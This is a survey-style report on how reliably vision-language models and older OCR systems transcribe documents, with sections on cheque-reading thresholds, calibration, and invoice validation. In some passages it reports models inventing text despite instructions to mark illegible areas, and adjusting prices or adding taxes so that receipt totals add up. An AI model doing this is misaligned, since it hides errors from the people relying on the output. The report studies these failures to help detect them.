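Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether the language prior can override perfectly legible letters. They made 500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean one-page documents from web text and altered about 5% of the characters in three ways: shuffling the letters inside words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replacing letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), or replacing them with random ones ("xkpmewqi"). They did not shuffle the Chinese text because Chinese has no spaces between words. They then turned the altered text into sharp page images. The correct transcript was the altered text, including its misspellings.

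The researchers ran 15 systems on this test, called FaithC4, and compared each system's word error rate on the altered pages with its rate on the originals.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Rise in word error rate on English pages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Vision-language models built for OCR | 5 | 0.1 to 3.4 |
| General vision-language models | 8 | 0 to 6.9 |

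Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, largely avoided this failure, losing at most 0.23 points in English, less than Tesseract did. InternVL3.5-4B had the worst result, and most of the other general models lost between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Many of the models were small, with about four billion parameters, but larger versions of two model families did no better than some of the smaller ones, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

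Lee and colleagues report the same ranking of the three types in all three languages, but the Chinese results fit it poorly. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, lost nothing, while LightOnOCR-2-1B, which is built for OCR, lost up to 3.5 points. In Korean, Tesseract lost little when letters were shuffled, but it already got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered pages.

### How often a model restored the original word

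The researchers sorted the errors on shuffled English words by what the system wrote instead, to separate rewriting from ordinary misreading. olmOCR-2-7B wrote the original, correctly spelt word in 58.63% of its errors. The share was 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0% for Gemini-3-Flash, Tesseract and docTR.

The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but they are shares of the errors only, because the categories add up to 100% with no category for correct answers. OlmOCR got 4.81% of the shuffled words wrong, so it restored the original spelling of about 2.8% of them. InternVL3.5-4B restored the original spelling in a smaller share of its errors, 46.37%, but it got 10.40% of the shuffled words wrong, so it restored more words overall, about 4.8%.

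Most of the lost accuracy was on unaltered words. OlmOCR's error rate on these rose from 0.42% on the original pages to 3.76% on pages with shuffled words. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them shuffled, so at these rates olmOCR would get two of the shuffled words and 21 of the others wrong. The error rate on unaltered words rose 7.3-fold for Qwen3-VL-4B but only 1.2-fold for Gemini-3-Flash. Missing words count as errors, so a few pages with skipped passages may account for part of the rise. A reviewer who checked only the misspelt words would still miss most of the errors.

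In a further test, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to return only that word. The model restored 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but none of the random strings, which don't resemble any real word. Among shuffled words, it restored up to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Several of the model's layers gave more weight to the altered words than to the original ones, so it had not simply skipped them.

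In about 4% of cases, the model returned an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. On a page listing an audiobook about the keto diet, it returned "keto" when the highlighted word was "health".

Correcting a misspelt word such as "problem" rarely does harm, but a model that makes such corrections may also replace a rare surname or drug name if it looks like a misspelling of a common one.

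### Characters that nobody can read

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested what models do when characters really are missing. Their KIE-HVQA test has 400 questions about images of documents such as identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions, with some characters blurred or covered. A question might ask for the number on a partly covered card. The correct answer includes every character that a person could still recognise, even if damaged, and has a space in place of any that nobody could. If the "ti" in "beautiful" is covered, the answer should have a gap there, even though anyone could guess the word. The rule makes more sense for an identity number, where the hidden digits can't be guessed from the visible ones.

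The score measures how closely the output matches the correct answer. GPT-4o averaged 30.21%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.03%. These are not hallucination rates, and they probably understate the models' reading ability. The models also had to sort characters by legibility, and they may have lost some points on that unusual task. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.78%) than on the unclear ones (36.13%), which would be strange if the test measured only reading ability. All three models have newer successors.

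### A low character error rate with invented names

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found invented text in transcripts of 175 archive pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators use the archive to reconstruct state violence and identify victims, so a wrong name could be a serious error. The pages come from poor black-and-white microfilm. The researchers compared 17 systems by character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters.

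Qwen 3.6, a general vision-language model, had the lowest median error rate, 1.72%, in reasoning mode. Its mean was 11.17%. docTR had a median of 5.74% and a mean of 10.23%. Qwen was much better on a typical page, but it failed so badly on some pages that docTR did slightly better on average. Vision-language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page, or repeated the same characters over and over when they reached a row of dots.

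Other errors barely affected either figure. Models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear, and replaced one person or country with another. Although they were instructed to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text and not to invent any, most of the models shown one area with no recoverable text wrote plausible words for it, and the words differed between models. Gardella and colleagues described examples but did not count how often this happened.

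The character error rate can hide such errors. On a hypothetical page of 2,000 characters, changing the surname "Pereira" to "Ferreira" takes two edits and adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate. Adding a line with the name "Carlos Silva" adds 0.65 points. If a traditional program misreads 20 e's as c's, the rate rises by 1 point, more than for either wrong name, but a reader can still work out what the page says.

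### Older recognisers on Greek and Arabic books

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two recognisers of an older type, Kraken and Tesseract, on 90 pages of ancient Greek and 140 pages of Arabic from printed books. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 4.1% in Greek, the same as the best vision-language model, and 3.1% in Arabic, against 10.5% for the best vision-language model. Tesseract, which had not been trained on such books, had a rate of 24.6% in Arabic, worse than all five vision-language models. Suitable training material seems to matter at least as much as the type of system.

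The researchers also altered characters, far more heavily than in FaithC4. At the strongest setting, the vision-language models' median error rates rose by between 12.6 and 42.5 percentage points in Greek and between 10.6 and 26.2 in Arabic. The older recognisers' rates rose by no more than 6.1 points in either language. Changing only the word order had little effect on any system.

Some of this loss may not come from rewriting, since strange sequences of letters may be harder for the models to recognise. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed by comparing the probability of each Greek token with and without it. For olmOCR, the image contributed less when the model wrote a wrong but real word than when it confused single letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the wrong words, so a fluent wrong word doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image.

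### Tests on numbers

These studies provide little direct evidence about digits. FaithC4 altered only words made entirely of letters. KIE-HVQA includes identity numbers but does not score digits separately, and the Uruguayan study gives no error rate for dates or numbers.

The random strings in FaithC4 are the closest comparison to strings of digits, because their letters are usually as hard to predict from their neighbours as digits are. Qwen3-VL-4B never turned a highlighted random string back into the original word, but it got 24% of these strings wrong, compared with under 4% of ordinary words. When a language prior doesn't favour a likely replacement, it can't help with reading either, so long account numbers and codes may be harder to read than ordinary text.

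Lee and colleagues also tested real product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, in 150 documents. Five vision-language models that extracted the codes directly from the page images had a median F1 of 68.6%. When a separate OCR program transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the codes out of the text, the median F1 was 93.5%. But those five models were much smaller than Claude, so some of the gap may come from Claude being better at finding the codes, rather than from the OCR program reading them more accurately.

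*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses 859 pages of financial documents, most of them legal agreements. Specialists marked 9,481 facts in these pages, including 2,930 numbers. GPT-4o then judged whether transcripts from 13 systems preserved each fact. Losing the brackets that mark a negative number counted as an error. The table shows five of the systems, some of them added in 2026.

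| System | Numbers preserved | Currencies and units preserved |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5, a small model built for documents | 98.76% | 54.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.59% | 97.06% |
| PP-OCRv5, a traditional program | 95.70% | 90.00% |
| GPT-5 | 66.83% | 92.35% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 52.65% | 64.71% |

A missing number also counted as wrong, so GPT-5 may have misread fewer than a third of the numbers. Its transcripts differed from the correct text by about 16% overall, and it may have left out whole passages. MinerU2.5 had the best score for numbers but lost almost half of the currencies and units. Dropping "million" from "5.2 million" is dangerous even though the "5.2" is correct.

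Overall text similarity was again a poor guide to how many facts a model preserved. The largest Qwen3.5 model shared slightly more words with the correct text than Llama 4 Maverick did (98.12% against 98.00%), but it preserved 89.70% of the facts, while Llama preserved 96.92%.

Even at Claude's 98.59% accuracy, a document with 20 numbers would have about a 25% chance of at least one error if the errors were independent.

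None of these tests used documents with numerical errors, such as an invoice with the wrong printed total. A model might "correct" the total to match the sum of the line items. The output would then pass an arithmetic check, and the supplier's mistake could go unnoticed.

### Teaching a model to leave a gap

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to correct typos. Lee and colleagues tried this with two models, also telling them that a page might contain some. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the extra errors caused by shuffled words fell from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points. But its word error rate on ordinary pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so the instruction is useful only where misspellings are common or important. The Uruguayan results also show that a model may not follow such an instruction.

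Training can have a larger effect. He, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on damaged text, first with worked examples and then with rewards for keeping legible characters and leaving gaps for illegible ones. It scored 58.05% on KIE-HVQA, against 30.21% for GPT-4o, and did about as well on ordinary OCR tasks as before. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, and the training data included receipts from the same collection as some of the test images.

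A gap in the output is useful only if the rest of the software can store it. If a database field accepts only numbers, a person or program has to supply one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends separate labels for illegible, absent and ambiguous values, so that an unreadable amount does not become a zero or a guess.

Some methods adjust the model's probabilities as it writes, to give the image more influence. They need no training, but they are unreliable. In the study of Greek and Arabic books, one such method, M3ID, lowered the error rates of two Qwen models in Greek by 1.06 and 1.73 percentage points but raised them in Arabic by 7.76 and 2.91. Another, VCD, helped in Arabic but not in Greek. An organisation would have to test such a method on its own documents before relying on it.

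### Comparing two readings

Repeated readings can expose an error without access to the model's internals. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the same model five slightly shifted, cropped or resized versions of an image. The software rejects the readings if they differ too much or are too long for the space the text occupies.

The test used 3,000 pictures of short text and a small model, LLaVA-Phi3. Without the check, about 101 outputs were severely wrong, meaning they had at least twice as many character errors as the correct text had characters. With the check, the software released 89.5% of the readings, and about one was severely wrong. A confidence threshold that released 90% would have let through about 53 severely wrong readings. The check takes about 4.5 times as much computation as a single reading.

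23% of the released readings still contained some error. The method is good at removing runaway text, which tends to change when the image moves slightly. But if a model consistently reads a badly printed 6 as an 8, all five readings will agree.

Using different models makes agreement more informative. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consensus Entropy* that correct transcripts of the same image resemble each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. They tested comparing transcripts on 1,000 pages that people had graded for accuracy. Comparing a transcript with one from Qwen2-VL-7B reached an F1 of 51.3%, against 36.1% when the same model looked at the page and judged the transcript. The comparison was better than GPT-4o as a judge at recognising bad transcripts, but worse at recognising nearly perfect ones.

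Zhang and colleagues also built a system that combines several models' answers and sends the image to a stronger model when they disagree. It sent 7.3% of the images to the stronger model and scored 907 out of 1,000 on a common OCR test, where single models averaged 852. Without the stronger model it still scored 902, so most of the gain came from combining the answers.

If two readers each get 98% of numbers right and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 4% of the numbers, which a person can check, and both will be wrong on only 0.04%. In practice the errors are never fully independent. For example, two vision-language models trained on similar text may both change the same misspelt name to its usual spelling. It is probably better to pair a vision-language model with a traditional program, since neither of the two traditional programs in FaithC4 restored a single shuffled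 word. Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining the two types, but say this needs more experiments. Even this pair can agree on a wrong digit if a smudge misleads both. And if a Xerox scan contains a false 8, both will correctly read it as 8, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

### Linking text to its place on the page

Software can also record where on the page each piece of text came from, usually as the coordinates of a box. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls this spatial grounding. *GutenOCR* (2026) presents a model that returns such boxes and points out that they make errors easier to find. Invented text appears as a box over an empty part of the page, and skipped text as print without a box. A simple program could flag both by comparing the boxes with the ink on the page.

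*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes showing the reviewer a cut-out of the source next to the extracted value, and storing the exact printed text separately from its interpretation. If the page shows "1.250,00 EUR" and the database contains 1.25, the reviewer can tell whether the software misread the characters or misunderstood the decimal comma. The proposal comes without measurements, so it is unclear how many more errors reviewers would catch.

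A bounding box doesn't reveal that a model has read a 6 as an 8 or replaced one surname with another, because the wrong text is linked to the right place and the record looks complete. The reviewer still has to compare the characters, but if the cropped image is shown beside the value, this takes a few seconds and doesn't require searching the document.

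## Amounts read from cheques and invoices

A person can check an amount against the image of the cheque in a few seconds, but a bank that handles millions of cheques can't do this for every one. Banks therefore use software that reads the clear cheques and rejects the doubtful ones, which go to a person. This was an early large-scale use of rejection, and the costs are simple enough that we can use them to work out where to set a confidence threshold.

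### A reader that rejected half the cheques

*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) describes a system that a bank began using in June 1996. The system first finds every area of the cheque that might contain the amount. This is easy on a personal cheque but hard on a business cheque, where the layout varies and the date or cheque number can look like an amount. The software then cuts each area into pieces of ink in several ways, since two touching zeros might be one character or two. A neural network compares each piece with 95 printable characters and a "junk" class for badly cut pieces. Grammar rules discard any sequence that isn't a valid amount.

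Each remaining reading has a penalty, which is lower when its characters fit the ink better. The software picks the reading with the lowest penalty. To get a confidence score, it converts each penalty c into a weight e⁻ᶜ and divides the best reading's weight by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the candidates are $1,234 with a penalty of 0.2, $1,284 with 3.0 and $7,234 with 4.0. Their weights are 0.819, 0.050 and 0.018, so the confidence in $1,234 is 0.819/0.887, or about 92%. The score compares only the readings that the earlier steps produced, so if the software never found the area with the amount, it could give a high score to a cheque number.

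On a natural mix of business and personal cheques, the system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. Banks considered a reader worth buying once it could read half the cheques with an error rate below 1%. A later test compared the system with its predecessor on 646 machine-printed business cheques.

| System and cheques | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
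| New system, mixed cheques | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Older system, business cheques | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| New system, same business cheques | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The 1% is a share of all cheques, including those that a person read. The software misread about one in 50 of the mixed cheques it accepted, and that rate matters more to a customer whose cheque no person looked at.

### The amount in figures and the amount in words

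A cheque shows its amount twice, in figures and in words. The 1996 system read only the figures, for simplicity and speed. Reading both lets a bank check one against the other, which most documents don't allow. The check works because a smudge on the figures doesn't affect the words.

KAE (2019), a customer posting on a personal finance question-and-answer site, reported sending a cheque for $1,234 to a credit card company, which recorded it as $12.34. The bank paid that amount. The company waived the late fees after an employee looked at the image. This is an anecdote, and nobody in the discussion established the cause. One person suspected a human typist. Another asked whether the customer should have written "$1,234.00", which suggests that a program expecting two digits for cents may read the 34 as cents when the writer omits the ".00". Whatever the cause, comparing the recorded amount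 with the words on the cheque would have exposed the error.

Current models can read a cheque's amount fairly well in both figures and words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several on 750 cheque images. GPT-4.1, working from OCR text, had an F1 of 0.994 for the amount in figures. GPT-5 also returned the amount in words, with an F1 of 0.957. If these scores were accuracy rates and the errors were independent, the two readings would differ on just under 5% of cheques, mostly because of misread words. Both would be wrong on fewer than 3 cheques in 10,000, and comparing them would miss the error only if both gave the same wrong amount.

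If one model reads the whole cheque at once, its errors in the words and the figures may not be independent. Vision-language models sometimes rewrite text to make it more likely, so a model might change the words to match the figures. It is safer to give the model each amount as a separate image.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the software's reading of a cheque has a calibrated probability p of being right. An error that reaches execution costs E on average, and a review costs R and finds every error. If the bank accepts the reading automatically, its expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it sends the cheque to a person, the cost is R whatever the value of p. Accepting is at least as cheap when

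(1 − p)E ≤ R, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − R/E.

If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $50, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/50, or 0.99. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.9999. If an error costs less than a review, the formula gives a negative number, and the bank should accept every reading.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they miss a share m of them, a review still costs R but leaves an expected loss of m(1 − p)E. The bank should then accept when p ≥ 1 − R/((1 − m)E).

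| Share of errors that reviewers miss | Threshold if an error costs $50 | Threshold if an error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 20% | 0.9875 | 0.999875 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.9998 |

The threshold falls as reviewers get worse, because a $0.50 review that misses half the errors is worth less, but the bank's total cost still rises. Reviewers can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. If they do this once in 10,000 reviews and an error costs $5,000, each review costs another $0.50 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.9999 to about 0.9998 even if they catch every error the software makes.

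The same reasoning applies to deciding whether an automatic reader is worth using. For every 100 mixed cheques, the 1996 system saved 51 reviews and let one error through. At $0.50 a review, it saved $25.50, so it was worth using only if an error cost less than that. A stricter threshold would have made sense for a bank with more expensive errors.

The theory of when to reject an input is older than the cheque reader. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejection and the general relation between errors and rejections. Under this rule, software rejects an input when the probability of its best answer is below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of rejection. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints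 Chow's earlier paper on optimum character recognition, published in 1957.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how rejections change with the threshold. If 1,000 accepted readings have calibrated scores that average 0.995, about five of them are wrong, and the bank can work this out without looking at the cheques. If the scores are miscalibrated, the estimate is wrong and the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections.

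### Larger amounts need higher thresholds

Errors can cost more on larger cheques, so the threshold should rise with the amount. If a typical error costs a tenth of the amount, a $500 cheque needs a score of 0.99 and a $50,000 cheque needs 0.9999. A single threshold would be too strict for small cheques or too lax for large ones.

The software has only the amount it read, though, and that amount may be wrong. If it reads KAE's cheque as $12.34 and treats this as the most the bank could lose, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/12.34, or about 0.96, and a reading with a score of 0.995 passes easily. But if the remaining 0.5% belongs to the reading $1,234, the expected error is 0.005 × ($1,234 − $12.34), or about $6.11, which is about twelve times the $0.50 cost of a review. A bank should therefore calculate the possible loss from all the likely readings, not only the best one.

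A higher threshold also means that people have to review more cheques. In the same discussion as KAE's anecdote, someone who works in finance gave rough estimates that software may send up to 30% of cheques to a person, although it misreads only 1% to 2%. If the 1% to 2% refers to all cheques and nearly all the misread ones are sent for review, reviewers look at 15 to 30 cheques for each error they find. At a rough $0.50 per cheque, that is $7.50 to $15 per error, which is cheap if errors annoy customers or lead to fees. The same person roughly estimated the final error rate at 0.02%, or one cheque a day at a bank that handles 5,000.

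### The evidence behind a threshold of 0.9999

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted cheques is below 1 in 10,000, a bank needs to test about 30,000 of them and find no errors. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29,956. For a rate below 1 in 100, 299 cases without an error are enough. A single error in the 10,000 case raises the required number of cheques to about 47,000.

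At $0.50 a review, checking 30,000 cheques costs $15,000. The test must also use cheques that resemble the ones the software will process, and only those it would accept. Even then, it measures only the average error rate across accepted cheques. Readings just above the confidence threshold are wrong more often than average, and a test of 30,000 may contain very few of them.

Published tests of document software are much smaller. *Beyond Logprobs* reports that its method was 99.1% accurate on the 80% of invoice fields with the highest scores. The test set had 267 fields, so the method made about two errors in 214. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

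### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by sorting outputs into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a program reads 1,000 amounts. It gives 800 of them an average score of 0.98, and 95% of these are right. The other 200 average 0.70, and 60% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.044.

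Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If a program is right 73% of the time and gives every reading a score of 0.73, its calibration is perfect, but the scores can't separate correct readings from incorrect ones. Researchers measure how well scores do this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

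*Beyond Logprobs* measured both for invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted. The model got about 26% of the fields wrong.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the model's tokens | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

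The combined score draws on several factors, including the OCR program's confidence, the sharpness of the image and the position of the value. It also compares the same model's answers to two requests. The first request lists each field by name, which pushes the model to supply a value even if the field is absent. The second is to list the values it finds on the page, so the model tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A value that appears only in answer to the first request is suspect.

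The combined score was much better than the others at separating correct values from incorrect ones, but its calibration was worse than that of simple agreement among five runs. Recalibration removed most of the calibration error. It uses documents whose correct values are known to replace each score with the accuracy observed at that level, while keeping the scores in order. Recalibration needs new labelled examples for each type of document. The invoice method had a calibration error of 0.237 on shop receipts, which recalibration on receipts reduced to 0.025.

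Even an average gap of 0.034 is far too large for a threshold of 0.9999, which allows an error rate of only 0.0001. Reviewers can use scores like these to decide which invoices to check first, but the scores can't justify paying a $5,000 invoice that nobody has looked at.

### How reliable a model's stated confidence is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, did this with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so on some documents it was little better than guessing. Gemini entered the wrong company as the customer's name with 95% confidence in one case, and gave the time of printing as the invoice date with 94% confidence in another.

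The models got only 52% to 64% of fields right, but the test was strict and counted a whole address as wrong if one letter was wrong. A bank needs to know how many fields it can approve automatically without exceeding a chosen error rate. With a limit of 10%, it could approve between 0.1% and 7% of fields using the models' stated confidence. The researchers' own score, which also used the page layout, an OCR program and the second model, did much better.

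| Highest error rate allowed among approved fields | Real invoices | Synthetic invoices | Advertising order forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1% approved | 68.4% approved | 41.3% approved |
| 10% | 49.4% approved | 72.3% approved | 70.8% approved |
| 20% | 66.5% approved | 81.6% approved | 83.8% approved |

On real invoices, lowering the permitted errors from 10% to 5% nearly halved the number of automatic approvals. Even 5%, the strictest limit in the table, is 500 times as high as 1 in 10,000. Real invoices were the hardest because their layouts vary, while the synthetic ones came from a few templates. A company that receives invoices from the same suppliers every month might get results closer to those for the synthetic invoices.

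### Right number, wrong field

Many of the wrong values in these tests are numbers that do appear on the page. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) gives an example in which a model entered a document's net total in the field for the gross total, which includes tax. The study also includes an ordinary misreading of a tax of 2.32 as 4.32.

*ExtractBench* (2026) includes a form that lists 49,412 units of water from one source, 11,510 from another and a total of 60,922. Gemma4 26B left the field for the second source empty and put its number and the ones after it one field too low. It therefore gave the total as 11,510 and entered the actual total, 60,922, as the amount of hydrocarbons skimmed from the water, which should have been 17.

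Lists of purchased items are especially difficult. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 receipts, hotel bills and tickets. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.74 across all fields but 0.58 for the lists of items, and GPT-5 had 0.71 and 0.49. A model with eight billion parameters that the researchers trained on similar receipts reached 0.80 and 0.64. The models also misjudged currencies, which makes an amount wrong even when its digits are right. They often took "$" to mean US dollars when the seller's address showed that it meant Canadian or Australian dollars.

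Newer models do better on tables, although the available scores don't translate directly into error rates. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 94.1 out of 100 for tables and 77.8 for forms. The best system overall, LlamaParse, got 94.6 and 81.8, but LlamaIndex, which built the test, also sells LlamaParse.

Unlike ordinary similarity scores, the new test deducts at least ten points from an otherwise correct page for a serious error, such as writing 1,250 as 1,350. In one trial, the researchers inserted decimal points into tables, changing 35 to 3.5, for example. An early version of the scoring program treated these changes as rewording and deducted too few points in 44% of the tables.

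### Right digits, wrong scale

A program can also read an amount's digits correctly but get its size wrong, for example by misinterpreting the decimal separator. In much of continental Europe, "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, while in Britain and the United States it means one and a quarter. When comparing numbers, *Perception, Layout, and Validation* treats the last point or comma as the decimal separator if one or two digits follow it, and ignores all other separators. This works for most invoice totals, but it would turn a fuel price of 1.459 euros per litre into 1459 euros, because three digits follow the point.

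Another cause is a heading such as "in thousands", which applies to every number below it. Nandula (2026) found in *Show Your Work* that such scale errors easily get past automatic checks. The study asked ten small open models 1,000 questions each about the financial reports of large American companies. A model had to give the number, its scale, the page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked that the quotation was on that page and contained the number.

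The best model answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence, and the worst answered 17.1%. Across all ten models, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale, 30% came from the wrong column or period of the right line, and 13% were about the wrong item. One question was about a nine-month figure from Bank of America. The quoted line contained four numbers, and a model chose −2,874 instead of the correct 3,145.

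A quotation can't expose these errors because it is genuine and contains the number. The page failed to state the unit for only 30 of the questions, and leaving those questions out lowered the share of scale errors only from 57% to 54%. Nandula suggests making the model quote the column heading and the unit as well, so that a program can check how they relate to the number.

When an answer failed a check, the software identified the check to the model and allowed one more attempt. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks. For four models it clearly increased that number, since a second attempt can find a line that happens to contain the wrong value. Reasoning at length before answering reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five models that had such a mode, though one also gave fewer correct answers,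 partly because it often ran out of space. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so larger ones may make fewer of these errors.

The heading that gives an amount's unit can be far from the number. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examined a long Indian financial document in which some tables are in lakh (hundreds of thousands of rupees) and others in crore (tens of millions). The heading was typically 13 lines above the number, and in one place 143 lines. Many programs split a long document into passages and give the model only the ones that seem relevant. If those passages don't include the heading, the unit is missing, and using the wrong one makes the amount 100 times too large or too small.

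Models can also make mistakes converting units. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a smaller model that found the right values but shifted the decimal point during conversion, so that −19,368.16 became −1,936.82. A company can avoid this by having the model copy the printed number and its unit into separate fields, then using an ordinary program to convert them.

### Checking one invoice

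The following invented invoice uses the continental style, with a comma for decimals.

| Item | Quantity | Unit price (€) | Amount (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 40 | 18,50 | 740,00 |
| Office chair | 12 | 94,00 | 1.128,00 |
| Delivery | 1 | 32,00 | 32,00 |
| Net total | | | 1.900,00 |
| Tax at 20% | | | 380,00 |
| Total due | | | 2.280,00 |

Each quantity times its unit price gives the amount, the three amounts add up to the net total, the tax is 20% of that, and the net total plus tax gives the total due. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends checking relationships like these, with a small tolerance for rounding. It also recommends checking that the invoice date comes before the due date and that a value is near the right label, such as "Amount Due".

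Suppose the software reads the point in "1.128,00" as a decimal point and records €1.128 for the chairs. Twelve chairs at €94 cost €1,128, so the first test fails. The second test fails too, because the three amounts add up to about €773 instead of €1,900. A single misread digit usually breaks a sum as well. If the tax is read as €330, it is no longer 20% of €1,900, and the net total plus tax falls €50 short of the total due. Arithmetic also catches many values in the wrong field. If the net total appears as the total due, adding the tax no longer gives the right result. On the water form in *ExtractBench*, the two sources should add up to the total, but they didn't after the numbers slipped.

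But the amounts on an invoice can still add up when the software misreads a separator. Suppose the customer bought no chairs. The invoice then has amounts of 740,00 and 32,00, a net total of 772,00, tax of 154,40 and a total due of 926,40. If the software ignores every comma, it records €74,000, €3,200, €77,200, €15,440 and €92,640. These values are all 100 times too large, but they still add up.

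Checking the arithmetic can't detect a missed "in thousands" heading when it applies to the whole document. Suppose a contractor's invoice for a large building has the same figures as the first invoice, but under the heading "in thousands of euros". The total due is €2.28 million, but software that misses the heading records €2,280. The sums still add up, because if a + b = c, then ka + kb = kc for any factor k, and the tax is still 20%. Similarly, if a company's accounts give both the profit and the number of shares in thousands, dividing one by the other gives the correct profit per share even if the software has missed the heading.

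Only a record from outside the document can show the right scale for an amount. For an invoice, this is usually the purchase order, in which the buyer recorded the items, quantities and prices before the supplier sent the bill. Many companies also compare the invoice and purchase order with a record of the goods that arrived.

### Account numbers and purchase orders

Account numbers often include check digits. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two. To verify them, the bank's software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1.

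For example, the shorter account number 1234 gets the check digits 82, because 123482 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. If the software misreads the 3 as an 8, the number becomes 128482, which leaves 54. One wrong digit always changes the remainder, because the difference between the two numbers is a single digit, possibly followed by zeros, and 97 never divides such a number evenly. Swapping two different neighbouring digits also changes the remainder. About one in 97 random numbers passes the test.

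Check digits show only that a number is well formed. They are still valid if the software picks up the buyer's own IBAN from elsewhere on the page, or if a fraudster has put a different account on the invoice, and the money then goes to the wrong account. The buyer has to compare the number with the one on record for that supplier. The table assumes that the buyer has such a record and that the purchase order gives prices before tax.

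| Error | Arithmetic | Check digits | Buyer's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs recorded as €1.128 | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Tax of €380 read as €330 | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| One wrong digit in the account number | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A different, valid account number | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| "In thousands" heading missed | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
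| Supplier bills for 14 chairs instead of 12 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

Purchase orders also help catch misread product codes. *OCR or Not?* (2026) reports that a model read the supplier's code "KL-840I" as "KL-8401", replacing the final letter "I" with the digit "1". Checking sums or labels can't catch this error, but the buyer's order would contain the right code.

In the OCBC study, checking arithmetic and check digits added little to the other signals. The documents contained no account numbers with check digits, and most of the wrong values were well formed. For example, a printing time read in place of an invoice date is still a valid date and is not part of any sum. The researchers expect such checks to be more useful on payment and trading documents, which contain account numbers.

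### Models that make the sums fit

An arithmetic check works best if the software reads each number independently, but a language model reads the whole page and may adjust one number to fit another. Wang and colleagues observed this on receipts, particularly with Gemini-3-Pro. Models sometimes changed a price or added a tax that wasn't on the receipt to make the items add up to the total. If the total was missing from the image, they sometimes calculated one.

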